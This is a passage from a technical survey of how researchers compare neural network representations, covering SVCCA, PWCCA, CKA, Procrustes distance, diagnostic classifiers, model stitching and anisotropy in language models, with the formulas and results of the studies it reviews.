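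The embedding layer, by contrast, was very similar to the embeddings of all the taggers at first and became less similar as training went on. Saphra and Lopez think that every language task starts by learning the same simple properties of words, which the language model gradually replaces with more specialised ones. The first recurrent layer also became less similar to the taggers early in training, before the similarity began to rise.

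The evidence that part of speech comes before topic is stronger than the evidence for any exact order among the tag sets. The coarse part-of-speech tagger had an advantage because it was trained on Wikipedia, like the language model, while the fine part-of-speech and semantic taggers were trained on a different corpus. Testing those two taggers on text from their own corpus raised their scores, but not enough to change the conclusions. The topic tagger was also trained on Wikipedia and still scored lowest, so the difference in corpus cannot explain its low score. When Saphra and Lopez switched to taggers that labelled the current word, the fine part-of-speech tagger scored highest instead of the coarse one.

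The study also bears on the claim that layers settle from the input upwards. The first recurrent layer reached its final form slightly after the second, whereas the SVCCA paper had found the opposite order in a deeper LSTM. Saphra and Lopez attribute the difference to their much larger training set, which gave the model enough data from the earliest epochs. This is plausible, because they took their first measurement after the model had trained on all 227 million tokens once, and so could not have seen the lower layer lead during that first pass. The result is a weak counterexample because the model had only two layers and the gap between them was small, but it shows that the order is not universal.

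### SVCCA and diagnostic classifiers

The usual way to look for linguistic categories in a network was, and still is, to train a diagnostic classifier, or probe. This is a small separate classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and predicts a category such as part of speech. If the classifier is accurate, the activations contain information about that category.

Saphra and Lopez ran diagnostic classifiers on their own model for comparison. The classifiers' results stayed fairly flat over training, although the language model was improving and its layers were changing substantially. They concluded that diagnostic classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns, and recommended SVCCA instead. SVCCA took hours because it could use a single tagger per category for all 50 epochs, while the classifiers took days because they had to be retrained for every layer at every epoch.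 SVCCA can also compare a model with a tagger on unlabelled text.

Researchers had another reason to distrust classifiers. With enough training examples, a classifier trained on random word embeddings is often more accurate than one trained on the layers of a trained model. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a part-of-speech classifier can do well by memorising each word's usual tag, and its accuracy then reveals little about the model.

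But this also suggests a different explanation for the flat results. If part of speech is mostly recoverable from the identity of the word, a classifier will find it from the first epoch onwards, and training may change how the model arranges the information without changing the amount. In that case both methods are right, because the classifier measures whether the information is present and SVCCA measures whether the layer is organised like a tagger's. Later researchers also gave classifiers a control much like the shuffled taggers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a measure called selectivity, the gap between a classifier's accuracy on the real task and on a control task.

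### Three objectives in one architecture

The next study, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), moved to transformers and examined how the training objective affects the way layers process a token. The researchers trained the same six-layer, 512-dimensional network on three tasks. The first was translating English into another language, for which they analysed only the encoder, the half of the network that reads the English sentence. The second was predicting the next token from left to right, as most large language models do. The third was masked language modelling, as in BERT, which means recovering tokens that the researchers have hidden or replaced. The main results come from 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, of which the two language models used only the English side. The findings also held for French and for other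 dataset sizes and initialisations.

Voita and colleagues first estimated how much information a token's vector carries about the token's identity at each layer. They sorted millions of vectors into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster and token, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the left-to-right model, this information fell steadily with depth, while information about the next token increased. It fell much less in the translation model, presumably because the decoder needs the identities of the source words.

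In the masked model, information about the input token first fell, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these stages context encoding and token reconstruction. In the first, the vector takes in information from the surrounding words and becomes a more general representation of what could stand in that position. In the second, it comes to represent a particular token. A single token's vector can recover lost information about the input because attention brings in information from the other tokens, but an entire layer cannot recover what the previous layer lost. For input tokens that the researchers had replaced at random, information about the wrong token fell while information about the original one rose, which is consistent with the two-stage account.

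Estimates of mutual information are unreliable for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so Voita and colleagues used PWCCA to check and extend these results. They first compared the same layer across models, using more than 100,000 tokens, or about 200 per dimension, which is ample for CCA. Models with different objectives differed much more than models with different initialisations. The translation and masked models were closer to each other than to the left-to-right model, perhaps because both use the whole sentence as context and have to keep track of the current token.

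They then measured how much each layer changes the token vectors, using the PWCCA distance between the vectors before and after the layer. The change shrank steadily from bottom to top in the translation model but not in the two language models, which fits the idea that language models first gather context and then turn it into a prediction. PWCCA ignores any change that a single linear transformation could produce, so these distances leave out some of what a layer does.

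Representations of frequent tokens changed more than those of rare tokens in the translation and left-to-right models, although the difference shrank towards the top layers of the left-to-right models. In the masked model, rare tokens required more change than frequent ones during reconstruction.

Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by stopping all the other tokens from attending to it at one layer and computing how far those tokens' vectors moved. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masking had trained the model not to rely on a token before processing the context. To test this, they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and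 the extreme influence disappeared. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

They also suggested why masked models had done better than left-to-right models as a starting point for other language tasks. The top layers of a left-to-right model have discarded much of the information about the current and earlier tokens, and the model can't see the later ones. They did not test this hypothesis on any of those tasks.

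The two-stage pattern later appeared in speech models. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) used PWCCA to compare each transformer layer with the features that enter the first one. In models trained to recover those features, similarity to the input fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end, while in Whisper, which learns from written transcripts, it kept falling. Randomly initialised models changed little from layer to layer, so the pattern comes from training rather than the architecture.

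### Comparing published models

Voita and colleagues could isolate the effect of the training objective because they trained every model themselves. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, instead compared models that others had released: variants of ELMo (most of them recurrent), GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. Their results apply more directly to models used in practice, but are harder to attribute to a single cause because the models differ in architecture, objective, size and training data.

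Wu and colleagues compared the models both neuron by neuron and as whole layers. For the neuron-level score, they found the best match in the second layer for each of the $n$ neurons in the first, and averaged the correlations:

$$\text{neuron similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \left|\operatorname{corr}(x_k, y_j)\right|$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_j$ are the values of one neuron in each layer over the same words. To compare whole layers, they used SVCCA, PWCCA and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a newer score that gives most weight to high-variance directions.

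The neuron-level score was high between layers of the same model and low between different models. The whole-layer scores, especially CKA, also showed considerable similarity between different models. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures can learn similar representations with different individual neurons, the case canonical correlation was meant to handle. In transformers, the residual stream automatically produces some of the similarity between layers of the same model.

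The comparison of whole layers supported Voita and colleagues' view that the training objective is important. A transformer version of ELMo was more similar to the recurrent ELMo models and to GPT than to BERT or XLNet, which learn from masked or reordered text. Lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones, probably because they are closer to the input words, which were the same for every model.

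Models from the same family were also more similar to one another, but they had usually been trained on the same data. To separate the effect of shared design from that of shared data, Wu and colleagues compared randomly initialised models, and still found greater similarity within families. They see this as support for Saphra and Lopez's decision to compare LSTMs only with LSTMs. It also means that some of the similarity between a language model and a tagger comes from their shared design, not from the tags, which makes the shuffled control more important.

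Wu and colleagues then used similarity to compare layers before and after fine-tuning BERT and XLNet on four language tasks, and found that the top layers had changed much more than the bottom ones. They predicted that freezing the bottom layers would therefore do little harm. With the bottom six layers of BERT frozen, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning on all four tasks, and training needed less than half the usual gradient computation. XLNet did about as well on three tasks but lost 1.5 points on the fourth, recognising duplicate questions. Freezing the top six layers instead gave lower accuracy on every task for BERT, and on every task except duplicate questions for XLNet.

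### Idioms in translation models

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, later applied the masking experiment on token influence to idioms, which are hard to translate because their meaning does not follow from their individual words. They studied transformers that translate English into seven European languages, and compared figurative uses of phrases such as "kick the bucket" with literal ones. The models translated roughly 80% of the figurative uses word for word.

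The encoder's representations of nouns in figurative idioms changed more from layer to layer than those of similar nouns in literal phrases, while nouns outside the idioms showed no such difference. Hiding one noun of a figurative idiom affected its other words more than in a literal phrase, and hiding a noun in the surrounding sentence affected them less. The encoder therefore seems to process a figurative idiom more as a single unit, with less input from its context. This pattern was stronger when the model paraphrased the idiom, whether correctly or not, than when it translated it word for word.

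Dankers and colleagues used plain CCA and kept every direction, because the small components that SVCCA discards might be the ones that mark a phrase as figurative. They also found that when they compared groups of words using about 5,000 vectors, the scores depended on how many distinct words the sample contained. To correct for this, they fitted the CCA directions on a separate set of more than 60,000 vectors, then measured correlations along those fixed directions for each group. Voita and colleagues had compared frequent with rare tokens without this step. These groups can easily differ in how many distinct words they contain, which may explain some of the difference they found, although the problem shrinks as the sample grows.

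### Similarity and use

None of the comparisons with taggers or between models shows that a language model uses a linguistic category to make its predictions. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational methods, used to find a property in a model's activations, from causal ones, used to study how the model uses that property. SVCCA with taggers and the diagnostic classifiers it was meant to replace are both correlational.

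A network's activations can contain information that the network does not use. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that classifiers could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network did not need it for its task. Saphra and Lopez cited a similar case, in which a classifier could read the correct tense from a translation system's activations, but the system often produced the wrong tense. They argued that comparing the structure of two networks should avoid the weaknesses of only looking for information. The comparison does rule out some misleading results, such as those from a classifier that memorises words. But a language model could still arrange part of its activations much as a tagger does without using that part to predict the next word.

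The score is also an average over many directions, so it does not show which ones the two networks share. Because both networks process the same words, they may share directions that track word frequency or position in the sentence, both of which correlate with part of speech. The shuffled taggers account for some of this overlap, but probably not all of it, since these features are more useful for predicting real labels than shuffled ones.

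A causal test would remove the shared directions from the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Saphra and Lopez did not try this on their language model, though Raghu and colleagues had run a related test on image classifiers. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, researchers in 2021 removed part-of-speech and other information from a model's activations and found that easily decoded information does not always have a large effect on the model's main task.

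Dankers and colleagues used the same kind of removal on idioms. They trained 50 linear classifiers, one after another, to predict whether a translation model would paraphrase a figurative idiom, and removed the directions that the classifiers used. Depending on the language, an average of 27% to 40% of the paraphrases then became word-for-word translations. This is direct evidence that the removed directions affected the output, but it is less certain what they represent, because removing information about word frequency instead changed nearly as many paraphrases (27% to 34%).

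## What a similarity score should ignore, 2019-2024

Any score that compares two layers has to ignore some differences between them, such as how their neurons are numbered. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that a useful score should not ignore this much and proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which soon became the most popular choice. Other researchers then found weaknesses in CKA, some of which matter more for language models than the problems it solved.

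### Why CCA ignores too much

The argument for ignoring invertible linear changes to the activations was that the next layer applies its own linear transformation, whose weights can cancel them.

Kornblith and colleagues objected that a score with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Let $X$ and $Y$ be activation matrices with $n$ rows, one per example, and $p$ columns, and let both have rank $n$, which requires $p \geq n$. Their Theorem 1 states that if a score $s$ stays the same whenever an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument, then for every $Z$

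$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so we can add $p - n$ rows to make an invertible square matrix $X'$. We can extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. If $A = X'^{-1}Y'$, then $X'A = Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$. The score of $Y$ therefore equals the score of $X$.

When a layer has more dimensions than there are examples, a linear transformation can move the examples to any positions, so a score that ignores linear transformations cannot depend on where the examples were. A trained layer and random numbers would get the same score. This is a practical problem for image networks, where some layers have more neurons than the training set has images. It is easier to avoid with language models, because more text is usually available.

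Having more tokens than dimensions is not enough, however, because chance correlations fade slowly. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the $R^2$ of a linear regression, meaning the share of variance in one whitened layer that the other layer predicts. A regression on $p$ unrelated variables will fit a share of about $p/(n-1)$ by luck. For two unrelated layers of width 768 over 2,000 tokens, the mean squared correlation is therefore about

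$$\frac{768}{1999} \approx 0.38$$

It takes about 77,000 tokens to bring this floor down to 0.01, and about 410,000 for layers 4,096 wide.

Kornblith and colleagues' other objection is about scale, and it applies regardless of the number of tokens. A network may compute the same function after a linear transformation of its activations, but it would not have learned in the same way. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance, and similar results hold for very wide networks. These directions also tend to recur in networks trained from different starting weights, which had similar leading principal components. Distances between examples depend mostly on those components, so the distances were similar too. In the layer just before the output, two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions, as many as there are classes.

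"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) concluded that a score should ignore changes in overall scale, as well as rotations and reflections, which preserve distances between examples. It should not ignore the stretching of individual directions. Any invertible linear transformation can be broken into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation (with reflections allowed), so a score that ignored both rotations and separate rescalings would ignore all invertible linear transformations, as CCA does.

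### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares how two layers arrange the same examples. For centred activations $X$, the matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product between every pair of examples, which is a simple measure of how similar the layer makes them. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two layers' matrices of dot products, treated as long vectors:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^{\top}, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

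The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form is convenient for language models because its matrices grow with the width of the layers, not with the number of tokens. Statisticians have used the same quantity since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient. Other versions replace the dot product with another kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. The common RBF kernel decreases with distance and can emphasise close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in most experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

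The link to the spectrum becomes clear when each layer is split into principal components. Let $\lambda_i^X$ be the eigenvalues of the first layer and $u_i^X$ the values of the examples along its $i$-th component, scaled to length one. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

CKA is a version of CCA that weights each pair of components by the variance they explain in their respective layers. If we set every eigenvalue in CKA's numerator to 1 and use the number of neurons in the smaller layer as the denominator, we get the mean squared canonical correlation.

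Suppose two layers each have two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. In the first case, the layers share the large direction perfectly and their small directions are unrelated. In the second, they share only the small direction.

| Score | Share only the large direction | Share only the small direction |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
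| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Both cases have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, so CCA cannot distinguish them. SVCCA keeps only the large direction, which holds 99.01% of the variance. If the small direction had variance 2, SVCCA would keep both directions and give 0.5 in both cases. PWCCA weights the directions in proportion to their standard deviations, 10 and 1, so the large direction has 10/11 of the total weight. In CKA, the large direction contributes $100 \times 100$ to the numerator and the small one contributes $1 \times 1$, and the denominator is 10,001.

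### Matching layers across training runs

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good score should pick the layer at the same depth.

| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
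| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing among nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time, so the CCA-based measures did little or no better than chance. Changing the SVCCA threshold did not help.

The result was quite different for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten encoders for English-German translation, each with 12 sublayers (alternating attention and feed-forward layers), and compared them on 75,804 tokens. Every score now did much better than chance. Mean squared CCA matched sublayers correctly 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%, when activations were taken after each sublayer's output had been added to the residual stream. The layers of these encoders all have the same width, unlike those of the convolutional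 network. Chance correlation rises with width, so CCA may have given the convolutional network's widest layers higher scores, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

In the transformers, CKA revealed a checkerboard pattern of similarity among attention and feed-forward sublayers. The pattern appeared at a point inside each sublayer where the network rescales every dimension separately, and it recurred across networks. CCA cannot show this pattern because the pattern depends on the rescaling, which does not change CCA's results.

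### Small components that affect behaviour

A similarity score shouldn't give most of its weight to large components if the small ones matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this on BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They proposed that a score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes.

One test deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. A change counted as detectable when the distance between the two exceeded the typical distance between BERT models with different starting weights. The test also trained a classifier on the remaining components to label film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

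| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formula for CKA shows why it responds so late. Between a layer and a copy that keeps only its top $k$ components, CKA is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \leq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

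Suppose a layer 768 wide has covariance eigenvalues that fall as $1/i$. Deleting the 97% of its principal components with the smallest eigenvalues removes 48% of the variance, but the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is still 0.987.

Orthogonal Procrustes, the middle row of the table, is an older method. It rotates one cloud of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains:

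$$\text{distance} = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, whereas the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Small directions therefore have more influence on the Procrustes distance than on CKA. After scaling each layer to total size 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. In the earlier example, the distance is 0.02 when the layers share the large direction and 1.98 when they share the small one.

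PWCCA did best in the deletion test but failed a test in which Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five positions apart.

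Both tests rely on intuitions about what should count as similar, so Ding and colleagues also checked whether larger distances corresponded to larger differences in performance. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two always rise together.

| What varied between BERT models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Classifier on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
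| Starting weights and layer | Classifier on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Classifier on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

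Procrustes was the best score or close to it in each of the first four rows. In the row on fine-tuning runs, the models performed about equally on ordinary test data but very differently on the misleading pairs, and PWCCA tracked these differences best. Some of its apparent oversensitivity to random differences was therefore sensitivity to real ones. No score did well in the last two rows.

There are few other studies of this kind. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes one in which researchers deleted neurons from image networks, and Procrustes and CKA tracked the change in behaviour better than the CCA scores did. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) also compares similarity scores with differences in accuracy, and adds tests where the right answer follows from how the researchers set up the models.

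### A few examples that dominate

The heavy weight on large components also makes CKA vulnerable to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out by how much. Take a centred cloud of activations and make a copy. In the copy, leave a share $q$ of the points where they are and move all the others a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

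$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the points that stayed in place. With 10,000 points, moving all but one has the same effect as moving that one the other way, because centring removes any shift common to the whole cloud. If the point started at a typical distance from the centre and the participation ratio is 100, CKA falls to about 0.001, although 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another.

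The limit requires an extreme outlier. Moving one of $N$ points by $c$ adds a variance of about $c^2/N$ in that direction. With 10,000 points, the outlier has to move about 100 times the largest component's standard deviation to match that component's variance. Davari and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network and found that the distance needed was large. But moving a whole class of images brought CKA close to 0, even though they chose a direction that let the same linear classifier label both the original and shifted data with over 90% accuracy.

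They also showed that a network's CKA values can change almost independently of its accuracy. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its original outputs while pushing the similarities between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. It was also 85.5% when they made the heatmap of similarities resemble a Christmas tree. In one of the altered networks, retraining had moved part of a single class away from everything else, which is consistent with the theorem.

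These networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations may not arise in many applications. Their experiments prove that CKA does not determine behaviour, but they don't show how often CKA is misleading for ordinarily trained networks.

A natural case comes from large image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith had found that very wide or deep networks contain long blocks of consecutive layers with almost identical representations according to CKA. In these layers, the first principal component held most of the variance. When one component dominates both layers, CKA reduces to

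$$\text{CKA} \approx \langle u_1^X, u_1^Y\rangle^2$$

so it compares a single direction and disregards the rest.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that direction to a small group of images. Most images had small values along the first component, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from different starting weights. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly. Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison eliminated the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

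The block was at least partly real. The layers passed on the same dominant component, and the 2020 study found that some of them could be removed with little loss of accuracy. But the high similarity held for only a minority of the images, and a researcher who saw only the heatmap would probably assume it held for most.

### Bias in small samples

CKA remains defined when dimensions outnumber examples, but its ordinary formula is biased upwards there. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had up to 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns, although the matrices were unrelated. For two random layers of equal width $p$ and $n$ examples, the approximation they cite simplifies to

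$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

At width 768 and 2,000 tokens, the floor is 0.28, not much better than the 0.38 for CCA. The bias is often smaller for real activations. The formula assumes equal variance in every direction, and if the variance is uneven, the participation ratio roughly replaces $p$, so a ratio of 20 would give a floor of about 0.01. CCA does not benefit from uneven variance because whitening makes all the variances equal.

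The bias comes largely from the dot product of each example with itself, which is always positive and carries no information about how examples relate. A debiased version of CKA corrects for it, much as Chun and colleagues' estimator does for the participation ratio. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare image networks with recordings of brain activity from people shown the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA fell to zero. With the recordings in the correct order, debiased CKA showed a small similarity for brain scans (fMRI) and none for magnetic recordings (MEG).

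Linear CKA is quite stable with large samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that it varied little between random subsets of 10,000 images. An RBF version that emphasised close neighbours varied somewhat more, even with 30,000 images.

### Similarity and interchangeable layers

All these scores compare activations without running the rest of the network on them. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried a more direct test called stitching. They joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another with a single affine layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If the combined network works, the second network can use the first one's activations after a simple conversion.

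Stitching usually worked well between networks of the same design with different starting weights, and even the worst joins kept about 80% of the second network's accuracy. But the conversion that made the activations most similar did not perform best. Csiszárik and colleagues started from the matrix that best fitted the second network's activations, then trained it to improve the combined network's output. As performance improved, CKA between the converted activations and the second network's own fell.

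In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the joining layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Successful stitches between different networks had an average CKA of 0.92 for one design and 0.88 for another.

A high score doesn't guarantee that two representations will work the same way in a network either. Rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at exactly 1, but the next layer will usually fail unless its weights are rotated to match. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that rotation doesn't change, which limits what any such score can establish about behaviour.

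Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the joining layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Dimensions chosen by training on the task gave better accuracy than those chosen to preserve the most variance. The size of a principal component therefore doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is, which is a problem for SVCCA as well as CKA.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two representations that compute the same function.

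### Choosing a score for language models

In language models, tokens can far outnumber dimensions, which removes some of these objections, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. With 500,000 separate tokens and a width of 4,096, the chance level is about 0.008 for both mean squared CCA and ordinary CKA. Debiasing CKA is still sensible, especially when comparing layers of different widths, and takes little extra work.

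Using more tokens does not change how CCA and CKA weight directions. CCA still counts a low-variance direction as much as a high-variance one, and CKA still misses changes in all but the highest-variance directions.

A larger sample dilutes a single odd token, but not the first tokens of sequences, which make up the same share of the data however much text a researcher collects. If sequences are 1,000 tokens long and every first token is displaced in the same direction, a displacement of about 32 times the standard deviation of the largest other component is enough to match that component's variance. Massive activations can have this effect. If two layers both have them on the same tokens, CKA will be close to 1 regardless of the other tokens' activations, and if only one layer has them, CKA may be close to 0. It is therefore worth computing CKA with and without the most extreme tokens.

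The right score depends on what a researcher wants to know:

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does one layer contain the same information as another, up to a linear transformation? | CCA | Too few tokens, and tiny directions that count fully |
| How much of one layer's variance can another predict? | Linear regression | Large directions decide the result |
| Do two layers arrange tokens in broadly the same way? | Debiased CKA | A few extreme tokens |
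| Has a layer changed outside its largest components? | Procrustes or PWCCA | Random differences between training runs |
| Can one network use another's activations? | Stitching | A badly trained joining layer |

Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores, and a disagreement between them can help identify what changed. If CCA stays high between two checkpoints while CKA falls, the layer probably still holds much the same information, with the variance distributed differently. If CKA stays near 1 while PWCCA falls, the change is in the smaller components, and finding out whether it matters requires testing the model's behaviour.

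## A few directions that hold most of the variance, 2018-2026

The weight that CKA gives to high-variance directions matters because such directions are common in language models. Researchers call this uneven spread of variance anisotropy, and equal variance in every direction isotropy. In practice, they have used "anisotropy" to describe a cloud of activations far from the origin, a few coordinates with large values for most tokens, and a few tokens with enormous values. Much of the disagreement about anisotropy comes from treating these as one phenomenon.

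### Common directions in word vectors

Before transformers, most language systems used static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined several published sets of these vectors, each with 300 dimensions. The words in each set shared a common component, the mean vector, whose length was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the individual word vectors. With the mean subtracted, about ten principal components still had far more variance than the rest.

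Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the mean and then removing each vector's projection onto the top few components. Their rule of thumb was to remove one component for every 100 dimensions. SVCCA instead keeps the largest components and discards the smallest as noise.

"All-but-the-Top" tested the removal of the top principal components from word vectors on seven datasets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. It compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe, agreement with the ratings improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the average change over all 14 was a gain of 1.7 points out of 100. GloVe gained 5.6 points on rare words but lost 2.6 on the oldest dataset. The top two components tracked word frequency, which may explain why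 removing them helped, since two words do not have similar meanings just because both are common.

### What average cosine similarity measures

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) looked for the same effect in models whose vectors depend on context. He ran ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 on sentences from a set of similarity tasks and, for each layer, averaged the cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had higher averages in their upper layers, with some exceptions. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, which generally gets narrower with depth.

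These numbers say less about the spectrum than they seem to. Scale every activation to length one and call the results $\hat{x}$. For two tokens drawn independently,

$$\text{average cosine} = \lVert \text{mean}(\hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

The average cosine therefore depends only on the mean of the scaled vectors. A cloud with variance 1 in each of 768 directions has a flat spectrum, but its average cosine is about 0.9 if the squared length of its mean is nine times the total variance. If all the points instead lie on one line, half on each side of the origin, the average cosine is 0 although a single direction holds all the variance.

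Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure based on the covariance matrix instead. The published formula has several steps, but they reduce to a rescaled participation ratio:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}$$

The score is 1 for a flat spectrum and 0 when one direction holds all the variance. It was below 0.18 for every contextual model tested, which means a participation ratio below about 139 for a model 768 wide. The models were therefore anisotropic by this measure too, but the score did not fall significantly from the early layers to the late ones. The increase in anisotropy that Ethayarajh found in upper layers came from a larger common offset, and the variance did not necessarily become more uneven.

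### One to three coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked where the high cosines came from. The cosine between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum over coordinates, so they could compute how much each coordinate contributes:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. They then removed the three coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the similarities, and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained.

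| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99% |
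| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 95% |

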